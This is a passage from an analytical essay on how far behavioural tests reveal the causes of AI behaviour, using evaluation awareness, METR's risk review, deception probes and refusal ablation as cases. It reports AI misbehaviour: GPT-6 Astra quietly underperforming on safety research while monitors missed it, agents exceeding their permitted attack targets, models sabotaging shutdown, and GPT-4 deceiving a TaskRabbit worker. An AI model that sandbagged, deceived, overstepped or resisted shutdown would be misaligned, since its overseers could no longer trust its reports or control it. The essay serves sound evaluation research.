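The survey lists three kinds of remedy: making tests more like deployment (the idea behind deployment simulation), keeping information about evaluations out of the training data, and suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested. The third comes closest to an experiment, because researchers can alter the internal activity that seems to represent this awareness, rerun the same tests and see whether behaviour changes. Woodward's standard for interventions requires the alteration to affect behaviour only through awareness, but it might instead make the model more careless in general.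 An equally large but unrelated alteration would be a useful control.

Unrealistic tests are a problem even when models don't notice them. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and copying itself. They rated none of the studies highly on whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, but one of its explanations for this weakness will apply to later models too. They think responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties, a difficulty toxicologists also have with poisons.

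### Why the record is good

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built an evaluation that tests whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will go beyond the target it is allowed to attack. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its new model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did.

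At least three explanations fit this large improvement. Astra may have learned to respect limits in general, in which case the result should carry over to different tasks. It may have learned to respect them only in situations that resemble the Hugging Face incident, in which case the result carries over only to those. Or it may have recognised the test, in which case the result is no guide to how it will behave in deployment. Running the same evaluation another thousand times would not help distinguish between these explanations.

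*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, from October 2026, shows how much can depend on such a choice. In it, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, examined the AI company Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. (A model is *misaligned* if it pursues goals its developers did not intend.) METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

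METR's explanation does not carry over to abler models. To see why, suppose that a catastrophe requires a model to be misaligned, to be capable of causing one, and to get past the safeguards. These two sets of invented figures give the same risk today:

| | Misaligned | Capable | Gets past safeguards | Risk today | Risk if 80% capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe because it is weak | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 8% |
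| Safe because it is aligned | 0.4% | 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.16% |

A developer who knew only the fourth column could not tell these cases apart, and in one of them would be badly wrong about the next model. Similarly, the toll-keeper's bridge may have stood because it is strong or because no heavy lorry ever crossed it.

Limited capability is a legitimate reason to think a particular model is safe, and it may be easier to check than good intentions. But this reasoning works only if testers can measure what the model can do.

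### Covert underperformance

In November 2026, OpenAI reported a finding that makes it harder to predict deployed behaviour from its causes. Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles while it was helping with safety research. To investigate, the company gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to improve AI capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. Astra did not say that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

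The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap. Anyone who predicted Astra's behaviour from Sol's would have been wrong, and could not have known this from Sol's results.

Because the tasks were matched, this is good evidence that the description affected the quality of the work. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. It adds that a model would arguably have been right to openly refuse some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

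The possible causes lead to different predictions. If the model holds back whenever it has ethical doubts, it should also hold back on ethically dubious work unrelated to safety, and work normally on harmless safety research. If the words "safety research" alone make it hold back, it will also do so on harmless safety research. OpenAI could test this by varying the label and the ethics of a task separately.

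The finding also matters for arguments that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited. A model that does poorly on a dangerous task may be unable to do it, or it may be holding back. OpenAI found the gap because it had another version of the same work, and Astra did better on that one. A tester with only the version that produced the low result would have recorded 10% as the model's ability.

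### Evaluating understanding

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued in 2023 that behavioural tests are better suited to measuring abilities than to detecting bad intentions. Developers who suspect that a model is hiding an ability can train it on the relevant task, which penalises it for doing badly. A model that pretends to be aligned behaves just as an aligned one would, so training has no bad behaviour to penalise.

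Testers looking for deception must therefore catch a capable model that is trying to avoid detection. Hubinger thought this could be harder than training a model that never becomes deceptive. He also worried that companies would have little reason to do more if passing a behavioural test came to count as being safe.

He proposes evaluating the developer. A company would have to show that it understands what sort of model it has produced and why training produced it, and the requirement would become stricter as models become more capable. He would keep behavioural tests as well, because they can still catch many failures.

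The main difficulty is that nobody knows how to demonstrate such understanding. Hubinger considered several methods and found each insufficient. In *causal scrubbing*, researchers replace whatever is irrelevant according to an explanation and check that the behaviour survives. But an explanation on which every part of the model is relevant passes this test automatically. Developers could also try to remove a behaviour by removing the training data responsible for it and retraining the model. Success would be impressive evidence that they know where the behaviour came from, but retraining one of the largest models costs about as much as the original training.

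A second objection is that people can be satisfied with an explanation too early. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations on the grounds that the tools retrieved real documents, yet the tools still hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. This causal argument overlooked other causes of error, such as misdescribing a real case. Doctors made the same kind of mistake with the heart drugs in CAST, and in both fields people discovered the mistake by counting outcomes.

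Hubinger's argument is strongest as an account of what behavioural tests can't show. It is far from ready as a practical standard, because a regulator who adopted it today would have to accept explanations that nobody can properly check.

### Is behaviour evidence at all?

Some linguists and cognitive scientists distrust behavioural tests for a different reason. Because people readily see minds in machines, these critics would need a theoretical reason to think a system could understand language before they treated its good answers as evidence that it does. One such reason would be *symbol grounding*, a connection between the system's words and things in the world.

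Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, turns this caution into a rule about probabilities and argues that the rule is absurd. Suppose these are the chances that a system understands language:

| | Has symbol grounding | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the test | 90% | 40% |
| Fails the test | 60% | 10% |

Under the rule, someone who knows only the test result should ignore it, so the overall chance of understanding must be the same, say 50%, for systems that pass and systems that fail. The numbers are consistent only if 20% of the systems that pass have symbol grounding and 80% of those that fail do. Failing the test would then be a sign of symbol grounding, even for a rubbish bin, which fails because it does not answer questions. Rushing shows that this follows whenever passing counts in favour of understanding in systems with grounding, failing counts against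 it in systems without grounding, and grounding adds to the evidence from a pass.

Rushing recommends weighing behaviour as evidence using the best causal models of how a system could have produced it, and revising those models when the behaviour is surprising. One of his examples is METR's report that GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, deceived a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit during testing into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out machines. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that people had prompted the model heavily along the way. On Rushing's approach, the episode is some evidence of an ability to deceive, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much of the behaviour the prompting explains.

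This seems right, but Rushing deliberately sets aside AI models that hide their abilities from testers, and after the Astra finding such models are no longer a minor exception. The causal models therefore have to include an AI model's reasons for doing badly on tests.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for causes directly, through *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. One common tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to detect some property, such as deception, from the model's internal activity. A reliable deception probe would help with Hubinger's problem because it would not depend on the model's behaviour in tests.

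Current probes are not reliable enough for this. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two published deception probes on answers that were false or sounded deceptive but involved no attempt to deceive. The model was being sarcastic, playing a game that allowed only wrong answers, speaking as a medieval peasant, or repeating a deceptive line as an actor would in rehearsal. The probes often classed these answers as deceptive. They seem to respond partly to falsehood or to dramatic language, which usually accompany deception in the data used to build them.

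Gupta and colleagues point out that the internal feature that best predicts a behaviour is often not the one that best controls it, so a probe can be accurate without identifying a cause. They add that some methods produce convincing explanations even of networks whose connections are random.

A better example is the work of Arditi and colleagues on why chatbots refuse harmful requests. In several publicly available models, they found a single direction in the internal activity that seemed to produce refusals. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing, which is causal evidence that the direction produced the refusals. The models' scores on general ability tests hardly changed, so the removal had not simply damaged them.

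### Grading the evidence

Gupta and colleagues propose that researchers state which of three kinds of claim their evidence supports:

- A *behavioural* claim is that a model does something at a certain rate in a specified setting, as measured by a specified evaluator.
- A *functional* claim is that the behaviour has consequences that matter for safety, such as misleading people, across a reasonable range of settings.
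- A *causal-mechanistic* claim is about why the behaviour occurs. Researchers have to support it by intervening and by testing other explanations.

Even claims about behaviour need some care. Gupta and colleagues graded one set of answers in several ways, using models that other researchers had made misaligned through further training. The share of answers that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which AI model graded them and how Gupta's team treated borderline scores. The team also trained a model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and design, and 5.88% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. A researcher who found a similar rate after training a model on harmful material could not attribute all of it to the harmfulness of that material.

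The difference between behavioural and causal claims matters most for prediction. In one set of experiments, some models sabotaged their shutdown mechanism, and the researchers described this as self-preservation. A later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and to the models' incentive to finish their task. Both explanations fit the original observations. If the later one is right, clearer instructions should solve most of the problem, but if the models were acting to preserve themselves, clearer instructions may achieve little and a more capable model could be much more dangerous.

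By this standard, OpenAI's finding supports the claim that the description of a task affects how well Astra does it, because the company varied the description while keeping the work comparable. The finding does not yet support a causal claim about the model's motives or anything else inside it. Managers therefore have reason to stop trusting Astra's unchecked safety research, but they can't predict which other kinds of work it will quietly do badly.

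Gupta and colleagues argue that behavioural evidence is enough to justify monitoring and further investigation. They reserve the highest standard for arguments that a system will remain safe when conditions change. This is their reply to the objection that demanding causal evidence could delay action against a serious danger, as calls for more evidence once delayed the regulation of tobacco. The division is sensible, since a false alarm usually does less harm than misplaced confidence.

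Causal evidence also has limits. Arditi and colleagues showed what produces refusals in the models and on the prompts they tested. A developer who wants to rely on the same mechanism in a new model has to check that it is still there by removing it and seeing whether the refusals stop. The new model might also refuse for a second reason that the earlier ones lacked, just as the heart drugs could cause death in a second way.
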